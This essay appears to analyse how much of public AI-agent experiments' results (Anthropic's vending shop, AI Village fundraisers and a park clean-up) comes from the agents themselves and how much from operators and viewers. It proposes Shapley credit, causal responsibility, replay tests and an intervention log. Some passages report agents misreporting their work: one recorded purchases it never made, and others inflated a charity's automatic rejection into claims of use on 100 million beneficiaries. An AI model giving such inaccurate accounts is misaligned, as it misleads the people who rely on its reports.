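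The real shop also provides some informal evidence. Backlund said in 2026 that, running on a newer Sonnet model, Claudius and Cash had divided the work sensibly and Claudius was better at avoiding prices that were too low. This comes close to putting a new model into an old set-up, but by then the agents could also buy goods themselves from sites such as Amazon, and Backlund gave no figures.

### Claims and trials since phase two

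In June 2026, Petersson said of the machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Lichtenberg (2026) reports the remark in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* and describes the experiment's premise as an agent running a business "with no human input". The article gives no profit figures, and no human manager appears to have run the same shop for comparison. The premise also conflicts with the restocking, approvals and rescues that Anthropic described six months earlier.

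The same article describes a less successful trial, in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made and ordered everything the night before. Petersson said that such agents do well with a single task but struggle with many requests at once. The Anthropic shop benefited from a year of repairs and from customers who knew it well, so its results may not carry over to a new shop.

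A newer trial should be easier to assess. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a vending business that Reflection's Beam model runs in the cafeteria of the AI company's New York office. Beam has to find suppliers and arrange deliveries itself, because Andon Labs does not supply the goods this time. People still approve bank transfers, and employees can suggest products and prices. Reflection plans to record the shop's net worth and the number and type of human interventions, while Andon Labs will replay selected moments with other models. Later, Beam will also be able to issue its own currency and make loans. If the shop's net worth rises after that, the new powers will explain the increase as plausibly as better management would, unless Reflection also keeps a shop running under the old rules.

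## Separating viewers' advice, labour and money from the agent's work

Customers who tired of haggling helped Project Vend's shop without meaning to. Other audiences help on purpose, as advisers who give the agent information or propose a plan, unpaid workers who carry out part of the task, or customers and donors who pay. One person can take on all three roles in a week, so a log should classify each act rather than each person.

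| Role | What to count | Example from AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggestions received and adopted, and how many of the adopted ones helped or harmed | A viewer told an agent that it could open a video channel |
| Unpaid worker | Tasks and hours, and whether the agent asked for them | A volunteer brought a group to a park clean-up |
| Customer or donor | Payments, sorted by how the payer found the project | A man who had met the agents during an earlier goal gave to their fundraiser |

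The count should also include suggestions the agent ignored. An agent that receives a hundred suggestions and adopts only the five good ones has shown judgement, and it deserves more credit than one that adopts all hundred, even if the same five bring in the same money. Harm from viewers is often easiest to measure in time. A viewer's request that takes up two hours of a 60-hour campaign uses about 3% of the agent's working time.

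How a payer found the agent matters because the operators may have attracted that person before the agent did anything. A T-shirt sale to a stranger who read the agent's advertisement is better evidence that the agent can sell than a sale to a regular viewer who wanted a souvenir.

### The fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

AI Village's first goal, set on 2 April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. Four agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with raising most of the money. The model set up the first donation page, sent a press release and ran a Twitter account that gained hundreds of followers.

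Viewers could write in the agents' chat throughout. Tekofsky describes visitors who reminded the agents to take breaks and play Wordle, asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw and inspired an attempt at an OnlyFans page. The operators had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. The operators also urged the agents to stop writing documents and progress reports, and replaced three of the four original models before the campaign ended.

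In April 2026, for the Village's first anniversary, newer agents tried again with the chat closed to viewers. They chose Doctors Without Borders and raised $510 from 17 donors, which AI Digest puts at about 26% of the 2025 total.

The donation records roughly confirm this. *AI Village Turns 1* (claude.opus.46.model, 2026), a fundraiser on the donation site Every.org, asked for $5,000 and received $505. It lists 16 supporters, one fewer than AI Digest counts. A single $5 gift made elsewhere would explain both the missing supporter and the $5 gap between the totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the agents' published total also included gifts made through Doctors Without Borders' own site.

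### Why the total fell

Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited to follow the agents in 2026, and followers had been the main source of donations the year before. Tekofsky attributes the drop in interest partly to the closed chat, which meant viewers could no longer poke at the agents or help them, and partly to lost novelty, because many people now use AI agents at work.

This is a reasonable guess from people who watched both campaigns, but other changes, such as the limit on outreach, could have had the same effect. After some recipients treated the agents' holiday thank-you emails as spam in late 2025, the operators told the agents not to send people unsolicited messages. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) reports that during the 2026 campaign the operator Adam extended the ban to websites that had not shown interest in the agents' posts.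 The agent then cancelled a planned appeal on IndieHackers, a forum for people who run small online businesses. The 2025 agents had no such ban, and AI Digest lists direct outreach among the methods that raised their money.

The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, having just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, an agent blogging platform with 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of the platform's 187,460 comments (99.9%), so it got almost no replies from others.

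Still, contacts in the world of agents did lead to some donations. One message on the Every.org page came jointly from a Claude agent and its human user, Evan, who had met the Village's agents during their "embassy" goal. Another donor, known on GitHub as AliKelDev, had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook. At least two of the 17 donors therefore had contact with the agents before the appeal. Their donations are better evidence that earlier acquaintance helped than that a hundred thousand comments did.

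Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, offers a further explanation. The agents worried that people would not trust a fundraiser run by AI, so they put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into reaching potential donors. Newer models are not better at everything. For example, GPT-5.4, which handled Twitter in 2026, gained barely ten followers.

Suppose each of these changes multiplied the total by some factor. Let c stand for the closed chat, n for lost novelty, o for the outreach rules, a for the focus on other AIs and m for the change of models and working hours. Then

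c × n × o × a × m = 510 / 1,984 ≈ 0.26.

If closing the chat halved donations and lost novelty halved them again, those two changes would explain a fall to a quarter, and the others need not have mattered. The outreach rules would explain the fall equally well if they alone had cut donations by three-quarters. If better models alone would have doubled the total, the other changes together must have cut it to about 13% of that doubled amount. The two campaigns give one equation with five unknowns, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

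Chance adds to the difficulty, because a few gifts make up much of the total. According to *Sprint to $500* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), the agents had raised $330 from 13 donors, an average of about $25, when they announced a 48-hour push for more money. The last four donors gave a total of $180, an average of $45. If those four had given about $25 each, the campaign would have ended near $430.

More runs would help less than they did for the shop in Anthropic's office because, as Tekofsky points out, the first fundraiser run by AI agents can't be repeated. The operators could run two new fundraisers at the same time, one with an open chat and one without, but they would have to keep viewers from following both.

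Visitor records might narrow down the cause more easily. If the main cause was lost novelty, fewer people would have come to the site from the first day. If it was the closed chat, people would have come but left sooner or not returned. If it was the outreach rules, few visitors would have arrived through links on sites that people read.

### How autonomous was the 2026 campaign?

Tekofsky writes that closing the chat lets readers see the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities". The agent gemini-3-1-pro makes the same claim in *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, describing the agents as "collaborating entirely on our own". AI Digest's timeline entry, which covers the campaign from 14 April, gives a different account.

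Much of the help came from one supporter, who goes by Minuteandone. GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it otherwise. Minuteandone also reported faults and proposed that the agents build a game. In its summary, AI Digest compares this supporter to a "one-person QA department", the staff who test a product before release. Closing the chat had blocked only one route to the agents. Volunteers on an earlier goal had reached them through GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can post a comment.

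Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that summary, so the table's last column lists what supports each item besides the summary's narrative. The table reuses the earlier grades for operator messages and also applies them to a viewer.

| What people did | Who | Grade | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned unsolicited outreach, then required approval for it | Adam and other operators | 4, an order | Two posts by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
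| Corrected a false fundraising target | Adam | 2, a correction | An agent's chat message and a post by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Repaired the tool for requesting approval | Tekofsky | None, a repair to the scaffold | None |
| Urged the agents to be more creative | Tekofsky | 4, an order | A few quoted words |
| Said that GPT-5.4 could open a video channel | Minuteandone | 2, a correction | A promotional video exists, but that does not show who suggested the channel |
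| Reported cut-off links under the videos | Minuteandone | 1, a fact | None |
| Complained that automatic thank-you letters were misleading | Minuteandone | 1, a fact | An agent's chat message quoting the complaint |
| Proposed a game | Minuteandone | 3, an option | A quiz exists, but that does not show who proposed it |

The false target is the best documented of these. The agents had read on one agent's page that the 2025 campaign raised $232. When they reached $235 from six donors, gemini-3-1-pro announced in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* that they had passed last year's result. Adam then told them the real figure. In a later post, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) admitted the mistake and gave the correct total of $1,984.

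The summary is less reliable about how long the mistake lasted. According to the summary, the agents believed the figure "for weeks" before the correction on day 378. AI Digest counts 2 April 2025 as day 1, so day 378 was 14 April 2026, only 12 days after the anniversary appeal went up.

*$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) also supports the summary's account of the approval rule. It reports that in mid-campaign the agents were waiting for people to review their requests to post on Reddit, GitHub and the Effective Altruism Forum. The summary adds that a bug in the new approval tool lost every request on the tool's first day. So the operators helped the agents with corrections but also held them back with the approval process.

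Minuteandone's record appears to show four suggestions, all adopted. That adoption rate probably means little, because a summary of highlights is more likely to include advice the agents acted on than advice they ignored.

All this help also had no clear effect on the money raised. The agents had raised about $300 when Adam corrected the target. If the campaign closed around 24 April, they raised roughly $25 a day before the correction and $19 a day afterwards, despite the higher target, the call for creativity, the video channel and the games. The comparison is weak, because donations might have fallen faster without the help and because friends of a project tend to give early.

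It would be fair to call the agents mostly, but not fully, autonomous. They built a 29-page campaign site, made the videos and wrote the games without step-by-step instructions, but people decided where they could advertise, told them what they had to beat and checked their work.

### Dollars per hour

The hourly rate depends on whether you count run-hours or agent-hours. The 2025 campaign lasted about 60 run-hours, so $1,984 comes to about $33 an hour. Four agents took part, which makes 240 agent-hours and a rate of $8.27 per agent-hour. AI Digest's timeline gives 66 "agent hours", but these are also run-hours, so the rate on that count is about $30 an hour.

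Run-hours suit questions about the show, such as how much an audience gives for each hour it can watch, while agent-hours suit questions about labour, such as whether four agents were worth running instead of one. Even 240 agent-hours overstates the time the agents spent working, because GPT-4o kept putting itself to sleep for days until the operators replaced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was present for the whole campaign, so if it raised more than half of the money, its own rate was above $16 an hour.

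The size of the fall in 2026 depends on the denominator. If the agents ran for four hours on each of the 17 weekdays from 2 to 24 April, the total was 68 run-hours, which fits Tekofsky's statement that the operators aimed for a similar number of hours. On that estimate, the agents raised about $7.50 per run-hour, 23% of the 2025 rate.

The number of agents is less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that 12 agents ran the campaign, but many of the Village's agents were busy with a role-playing game during the campaign's second half, and about four seem to have done most of the fundraising. With four agents, the campaign would have raised about $1.88 per agent-hour, again 23% of the 2025 rate. With 12, it would have raised about 63 cents, or 8%. A reader who saw only the 8% figure would think the agents had become more than ten times worse at fundraising.

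None of these rates is net of costs. In the comments under *Season Recap of the Village*, a member of the team put the cost of running the models and computers at about $3,700 a month, excluding development work. One month's cost was nearly twice what the agents raised in 2025. The team member added that the aim was to find out how well agents could do the task, so the loss doesn't make the project a failure by its own standard. But the fundraiser can't be called a net gain for charity unless the funders would otherwise have spent the money on something no more useful.

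### How much would donors have given anyway?

A donation counts as extra only if the donor would not have given the money to charity otherwise. If donors give a total of G and would have given a share d of it anyway, the campaign's extra contribution is

G × (1 − d).

If a quarter of the 2025 money would have gone to charity regardless, the extra sum was $1,488. If three-quarters would have, it was $496, which is less than the 2026 total of $510 if all of that was extra. Nothing suggests the two years differed so widely, but the totals alone can't establish that the 2025 agents did more good.

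The answer also depends on whether the gain is measured for one charity or for all charities together. If someone moves a planned $50 gift from one charity to another, the second charity gains $50 but total giving stays the same. Some donors may have done this in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appealed for money on the Effective Altruism Forum, because many of the forum's readers already give to health charities.

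The donors' messages offer a little evidence about whether the 2026 gifts would have been made anyway. All five messages left with gifts on claude.opus.46.model's page thank, praise or congratulate the agents, while only two mention the merits of the charity. People who wrote "Good job guys" to a group of AI models were probably not about to give the same sum to Doctors Without Borders that day, so their gifts are more likely to be extra money for the charity. But these gifts also depended on the novelty of the fundraisers.

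A commenter on the 2025 recap asked how much anonymous humans would have raised with the same campaign. The team had no prediction either way, and nobody could give a much better answer without asking the donors.

Asking the 17 donors individually would take little effort. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, separates returning donors from new ones. In its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 155 returning donors account for 62% of the funds and 195 new ones for the other 38%. The Village could divide its donors into people who already followed the project, people whom an agent's post or message reached, and people who came through the press or a friend. It could also ask whether they would have given the money to another charity, which would provide a rough estimate of d, though donors may give answers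 that flatter themselves.

### The park clean-up

In February 2026 the operators told the agents to adopt a park and get it cleaned, which required human labour because the agents could not pick up litter themselves. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* recounts how the agents searched public complaint records and chose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. They worked four hours a day for five days.

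The agents formally requested human helpers but received no reply. Still, 13 people had signed up by Friday 13 February, ten of them for Devoe Park. One volunteer for Mission Dolores mentioned the agents' article on why parks stay dirty, so the agents clearly deserve credit for that sign-up. The agents postponed the San Francisco event after the city's parks department asked for three to four weeks' notice.

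A volunteer named Alice did the most to bring people in. She offered to spread the word on Tumblr, then organised a group of four. Sign-ups for Devoe Park rose from six on Thursday to ten on Friday, and her group could account for the whole increase. The volunteers also coordinated among themselves on GitHub, where Alice joked that "now we just need the robots to figure out that everyone's coming". The agents deserve some credit for Alice's help, since she liked their project and came to them. But if she found the others through her own contacts, their labour was a human-driven result.

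That Thursday Alice had also cleaned a park in Philadelphia and sent the agents before-and-after photographs. AI Digest calls this the project's first documented clean-up. The agents' articles were probably a cause, since she reported the work to the agents. But nobody had asked her to do it, and the agents had not chosen the park or planned the day, so the clean-up is better listed as something they inspired than as something they organised.

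The agents nearly wasted their volunteers' time. All their documents for Devoe Park gave the address of a different park three miles away. Gemini 3 Pro noticed two days before the event, and the agents corrected dozens of files. The agents had made this error themselves, but they deserve credit for catching it.

The clean-up was due at noon on Saturday 14 February. AI Digest's takeaway credits the agents with "successfully recruiting real humans to clean a park", but its summary ends the day before. People probably did turn up and clean something, because AI Digest later listed a toolkit for organising clean-ups that draws on "real experience" of the one at Devoe Park, and recorded that the agents added "Devoe metrics" to their files on 19 February. But neither page gives the number of people who came or the amount of litter they removed, and the agents produced both the toolkit and the metrics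 themselves. A headcount from one of the volunteers or a dated photograph would be much stronger evidence.

Until then, the evidence shows only that 13 people signed up. Reporting 13 volunteers would be a mistake, because people who sign up for free events often don't attend.

### Viewers as the market

Closing the chat ended most of the advice, but the same viewers could still buy things. By one of the operators' accounts, they closed it during the merchandise contest of summer 2025, in which the agents made about $200 in sales. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, and Tekofsky puts its competitors at about $40. If two of them made $40 each, the agents' profits came to $206, which is more than their sales, so one of the figures is probably mislabelled. Before the chat closed, viewers also fooled the agents with stories about surging squirrel stocks, so some potential customers were also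 wasting the agents' time.

The newsletters came later, when the chat had certainly closed. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers on the publishing platform Substack in one week, the most of any agent, and had 106 when Tekofsky reported. Tekofsky calls both results "almost fully autonomous" but adds that viewers were often the audience and the customers.

That addition matters more for judging the agents' skill than their autonomy. The agents may well have written every post and designed every shirt without help. But they sold to people who were already watching them, so the results are weak evidence of whether they could find customers as an unknown shop or newsletter. Growth was slow after the first week, which is consistent with most of the audience having already subscribed, although Opus 4.5 had also moved on to other goals.

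Like Claudius's profits, an agent's customer numbers need checking against outside records. The agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for welfare benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite and probably automatic rejection. According to Kozobarich, the agents recorded the reply as a sign of interest and kept exaggerating it. By the end they were telling other charities that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

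## Estimating how much each party contributed

Counting what operators and viewers did doesn't show how much of the result they caused. We can define a party's contribution as the outcome with that party minus the outcome without it, when everything else stays the same. Suppose an agent runs a fundraiser and we know how much each combination of parties would have raised. "Operators" means only their help during the run, since the set-up is the same for every combination. "Audience" means people who already follow the project, so an agent without an audience can still collect money from strangers.

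| Who takes part | Money raised |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | $200 |
| Agent and operators | $500 |
| Agent and audience | $1,400 |
| All three | $2,000 |
| Anyone, without the agent | $0 |

Removing the agent reduces the fundraiser's total by $2,000, removing the operators by $600 and removing the audience by $1,500. These losses add up to $4,100, more than twice that total.

The sum is too large because some of the money depends on more than one party. The agent can raise $200 alone. Help from the operators adds $300, and an audience adds $1,200. The last $300 appears only when all three take part, perhaps because the operators repair the donation page just as a crowd of viewers arrives. Removing one party at a time counts the money that needs two parties twice and the money that needs three parties three times:

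200 + 2 × 300 + 2 × 1,200 + 3 × 300 = $4,100.

The fundraiser would have made $1,500 less without its audience, but it is misleading to say that the audience raised $1,500 of the $2,000, because the same reasoning would also credit the agent with raising all $2,000.

### Dividing the total

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total without counting any dollar twice. If the parties join one at a time, the amount each one adds depends on who is already there. The Shapley value credits each party with the average amount it adds across every possible order of joining.

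| Order of joining | Agent adds | Operators add | Audience adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, operators, audience | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |
| Agent, audience, operators | $200 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Operators, agent, audience | $500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Operators, audience, agent | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Audience, agent, operators | $1,400 | $600 | $0 |
| Audience, operators, agent | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$1,050** | **$250** | **$700** |

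In general, if there are n parties and v(S) is the outcome when only the group S takes part, party i receives

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that leaves i out. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, set out four conditions that only this rule satisfies. The shares add up to the total, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and two parties that always add the same amount get equal shares. The fourth is that a party's share of two results combined equals the sum of its shares of each. They concede that this one is harder to defend, because the two results may depend on each other.

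The division also depends on how we group people into parties. Suppose the audience consists of advisers and donors, and neither group adds anything without the other. Counting them as two parties instead of one lowers the agent's share from $1,050 to $825 and raises the audience's combined share from $700 to $950.

The $1,050 is the agent's share of the credit and doesn't measure its ability. The agent alone raises only $200. If its followers became more generous, so that the agent and audience raised $2,600 together and all three parties raised $3,200, the agent's share would rise to $1,650 even though the agent itself had not improved. Someone who wants to use the agent elsewhere needs to know what it achieves with the help available there.

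Dividing credit fairly can also encourage bad choices. Suppose an operator can use either a home-made mailing tool that raises $100 or a stranger's free tool that raises $1,000 with no work from the operator. A fair division gives the operator $100 of credit for the first and none for the second. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that this conflict can arise under any rule that meets the first two conditions and a weaker version of the fourth. Similarly, operators who want to report a high percentage for their agent have a reason to turn away useful help.

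The biggest practical problem is that a real experiment produces only one row of the first table, here the $2,000. If nothing happens without the agent and help never lowers the total, the agent's share could be anywhere from $667, if all three parties were indispensable, to $2,000, if the agent needed nobody. AI Village's two fundraisers don't supply a second row, because the models and outreach rules changed along with the chat.

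### When either helper would have been enough

Removing one party at a time sometimes identifies no cause. Suppose two viewers each tell the agent that its donation link is broken, and either message would have been enough for the agent to fix it. The agent would still have fixed the link if either viewer had said nothing, so neither seems to have contributed.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation covers such cases. As Chockler and Halpern explain in *Responsibility and Blame*, an event is a cause of an outcome under this definition if three conditions hold. The event and the outcome must both have happened. The outcome must depend on the event, either as things were or after some change to other facts, and the outcome must still occur after that change if the event does. The cause must include nothing superfluous, so a viewer's message combined with an unrelated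 event does not qualify.

If the agent reads both messages before it acts, each is a cause, because the repair would depend on either one if the other had never arrived. If the agent fixes the link after the first message, only that message is a cause. Under the definition, we can hold fixed that the agent never acted on the second message, so the second message could not have produced the repair. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from a log that lists only the arrival of the messages, so the log should also record which messages the agent acted on.

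Chockler and Halpern then define a degree of responsibility,

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree zero. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winners has degree 1. Those six degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of the result in the way Shapley values are.

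The measure suits AI Village's park event. Removing the event's host, Larissa Schiavo, would not have cancelled it, because two guests had also agreed to host. The event would have depended on Schiavo only if both had dropped out, so Schiavo's degree is 1/3 instead of zero. The operators' order to use a park had no known substitute. If the agents would not otherwise have held an event by 18 June, the order has degree 1.

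What people knew also matters. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame for an act as the degree of responsibility they should expect it to have, given what they know. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, but nobody knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. Similarly, an operator might answer ten routine questions without knowing which answer will decide the run. These definitions leave out intentions, so they don't settle who deserves moral praise.

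*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a further refinement that takes account of what is normal. The park event needed both electricity for the agents' computers and an order to do without a permit. Most people would mention only the order, because it was unusual.

### Tests that supply the missing outcomes

Operators can find some of the missing outcomes by running all or part of the task again.

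| Test | What it estimates | Main cost | What the open world makes unrepeatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with a frozen scaffold and silent operators | The result without help during the run | A full run for each repeat | Websites change, and some people already know the agent |
| Close the chat | The result without viewers' advice in chat | Lost advice and perhaps lost donors | An audience's first encounter with the agents |
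| Replay from a saved state without one message | The effect of that message | Saved states and dozens of continuations | Emails already sent and the replies they received |
| Offer hints at random | The average effect of a hint | Longer delays when the operators withhold help | Each difficulty arises once, and old hints stay in memory |
| Run one agent in place of a group | What the other agents added | One more run, with fewer agent-hours | The group's old pages and contacts remain |

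Closing a chat once, as AI Village did, mixes the effect of losing viewers' advice with the effects of everything else that changes afterwards. Opening the chat on randomly chosen days would separate these effects better, although on closed days the agents would still have advice from open days in their notes.

A replay needs a control, because an agent that fails when operators withhold a message may just have been unlucky. The operators should replay the moment several times with the message and several times without it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a similar control on 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop. They go back to a chosen step, replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of five continuations with the original action from the success rate with the replacement. When they replayed the agent's own action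 at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the control, they could have credited those successes to a correction that had no effect.

Restoring the moment exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots of 24 states in a simulation whose tools failed at random. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have revealed no fault. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed the differences. The omission did not change any final result, but a fixed rule was choosing the actions, so the effect on a real agent is unknown.

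In public experiments, the other people are a bigger obstacle. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) excludes real tools with side effects, since a replay can't unsend an email. One solution is to rebuild the real attempt as a simulation, as *Memphis* (2026) does for an agent called Seb, which had tried to get lamps made. Some simulated trials included a hint with much of what Seb had found out for itself, such as where to buy parts and who could wire them. The hint raised the model Sol's average from 1.0 lamps per trial (95% interval 0.0 to 2.6) to 9.2 (7.4 to 11.2).

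The effect of a hint depends heavily on its content, so an average across hints means little unless they are of the same kind. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compared prompts from the same 116 saved states in a household task. Telling six models to consider how the task's requirements depended on one another changed their success rates by between −2.8% and +5.2%. Adding a worked example raised one model's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3% but lowered another's from 89.7% to 85.3%.

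Randomising help in a live run takes less work than building a simulation. Suppose an agent gets stuck 40 times, and each time a coin toss decides whether the operators give a hint. It recovers within an hour in 14 of the 20 cases with a hint and 8 of the 20 without one. The hints seem to raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 59. Operators should exclude emergencies from the coin toss, because withholding help in those cases could hurt someone.

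Tekofsky reports that in AI Village's few tests of one agent in place of the group, the single agent typically did about as well. Tekofsky gives no figures, so this is only modest evidence, but it agrees with another study. *PACE* (2026) collected 358 comparisons and found that groups beat a single agent's single attempt in only 37% of them. Groups did better on financial research that agents could split up, and worse on software and planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order.

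Similar totals can hide large effects that cancel out. The Village's group chat spread the false contact list, but it helped some agents in a contest to play the most games. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the operators repeated the contest without letting agents share information in the group chat, the agents stuck with whichever game they had found first. The chat thus contributed to the scores of the agents that switched, so the original contest is a poor ranking of the agents' separate abilities.

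### Tracing a failure to one step

Researchers who debug agents have the related problem of finding the step that made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 tasks drawn from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, the paper uses the earliest.

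Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. When language models were used to reproduce the labels, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time, only slightly better than the roughly 11.6% that random guessing would score on the same mix of tasks.

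Scores have risen since then. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the best method matched the labelled step in 45% of 126 Who&When runs, compared with 12% for random choice. But a method may score well only because the labels tend to fall at similar points in the runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right in 88% of one set of runs and 96% of another.

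The labels are also doubtful, because a reader can only guess what would have happened after a correction. Who&When Pro, a successor to the first dataset, avoids this problem. According to *ReCast* (2026), the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro were each produced by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed, so their causes are known.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested labels that identify the decisive step in natural failures. They restarted a coding agent many times from points along 47 failed runs and recorded how often it succeeded from each point. They took a sharp fall in the success rate as the sign of a decisive step. Four OpenAI models, acting as judges, picked that step in only 7 of their 188 answers, and at 66% of the steps they named, the chance of success did not drop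 at all. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined gradually over many steps, so asking for one decisive mistake was a poor question for those runs.

Models do better when they only have to find a repair. In *ReplayRCA*, Grok 4.7 was the best of 13 models, choosing single corrections that raised the success rate by 51 points over the control. But a successful repair doesn't have to correct the original mistake, because a late action can sometimes rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

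### Explaining a success in the same way

The method of Shen and colleagues can be turned round to explain success. Let V(t) be the chance of success after step t. A successful run ends with a chance of 1, so the changes over all its steps add up to

Σ [V(t) − V(t − 1)] = 1 − V(0),

where V(0) is the chance before the first step. An operator's message can count as a step. Suppose an agent organising a party has a 10% chance of success at the start and a 15% chance just before an operator tells it to use a park. The order raises the chance to 70%, and the agent's later work takes it to 100%. The order accounts for 55 of the 90 points gained, or 61%, and the agent's own steps for the other 35.

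These numbers depend on what the operators do in the reruns. If they would eventually suggest a park in almost every rerun, the chance of success was already close to 70% before the order, so the order seems to add very little. Measuring how much the agent needed the order requires that the operators give no further help in any of the reruns.

Another approach is to delete a step from a successful run and see whether the rest still works. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to train agents to avoid wasted steps, also deleting any later steps that have become impossible. If the run still succeeds, the deleted steps were unnecessary, but a failure doesn't prove they were needed. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom, then returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. Deleting only the return makes the run fail, although the whole detour was unnecessary.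 Similarly, an operator's correction may look essential when it only undid that operator's earlier bad advice.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deleting a step because that puts the agent in an unnatural situation, and instead has the agent choose its action again at that step. This objection applies less to an operator's message than to the agent's own steps, since agents often work for hours without receiving a message. The paper also points out that a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, by changing what the agent chooses later. Hints often work this way, so a test of a hint's effect should let the agent make new choices from that point on.

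Having a model identify the turning point from a successful run's log gives much weaker evidence than rerunning the agent. The newest judge models that Shen and colleagues tested flagged a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs by one agent and in all 10 by another. Such models could just as easily label a routine step brilliant.

One bad step can ruin a run, but a success may have no turning point because it may need every step. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divided the credit for a 13-step puzzle in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. When the baseline was an agent that moves at random, nearly every step earned about the same credit. When the baseline was an agent that could already find its way around, more of the credit went to steps such as picking up the key and opening the door. Credit for a public agent also depends on the baseline, for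 example whether the agent is compared with a weaker model or with a competent person.

The reruns also take a lot of time. Shen and colleagues needed about 331 continuations per failure and could rebuild only 74% of the runs they tried. The park event took 48 run-hours, so 331 continuations from evenly spaced points would take nearly 8,000. Testing one message would take far less time. When the operators told the agents to use a park, 14 run-hours remained, so 20 continuations with the order and 20 without it would take 560 run-hours. A test of that size would reliably detect only an effect of roughly 40 percentage points or more, and the operators would have to simulate every venue, guest and volunteer.

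## Publishing a record that outsiders can check

Rerunning a public experiment can take hundreds of run-hours, but logging what people do during the original run may take only a few minutes a day. Outsiders can use this intervention log to see where the agent received help, and anyone who reruns the experiment can use it to identify which message to leave out.

### The fields of the log

Each entry describes one act by one person. Scaffold changes and ignored suggestions get entries too.

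| Field | What to write | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The date and clock time | Nobody can tell whether help came before or after a breakthrough |
| Source | Operator, viewer or other outsider, with a fixed code for each person | Twenty messages from one devoted viewer look like twenty helpers |
| Channel | Public chat, private message, email, phone call or code change | Help outside the chat disappears |
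| Asked | Whether the agent requested the help | Help that the agent obtained looks like a rescue |
| Content | The exact words or the exact change | Nobody can check the grade |
| Grade | 1 (a fact) to 6 (doing the work), or the kind of scaffold change | A spelling correction counts as much as a business decision |
| Adopted | Whether the agent acted on it, and when | Ignored advice counts as help |
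| Milestone | The stage of the task that it affected | Readers cannot connect the help with the result |
| Scaffold version | The number of the version in use | Results from different scaffolds get mixed |

Whether an agent asked for help matters because an agent that notices it lacks a password and asks for one has done part of the work, unlike one that sits idle until an operator notices. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on complex tasks the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupted it. About 12% of its stops were requests for missing passwords or other access.

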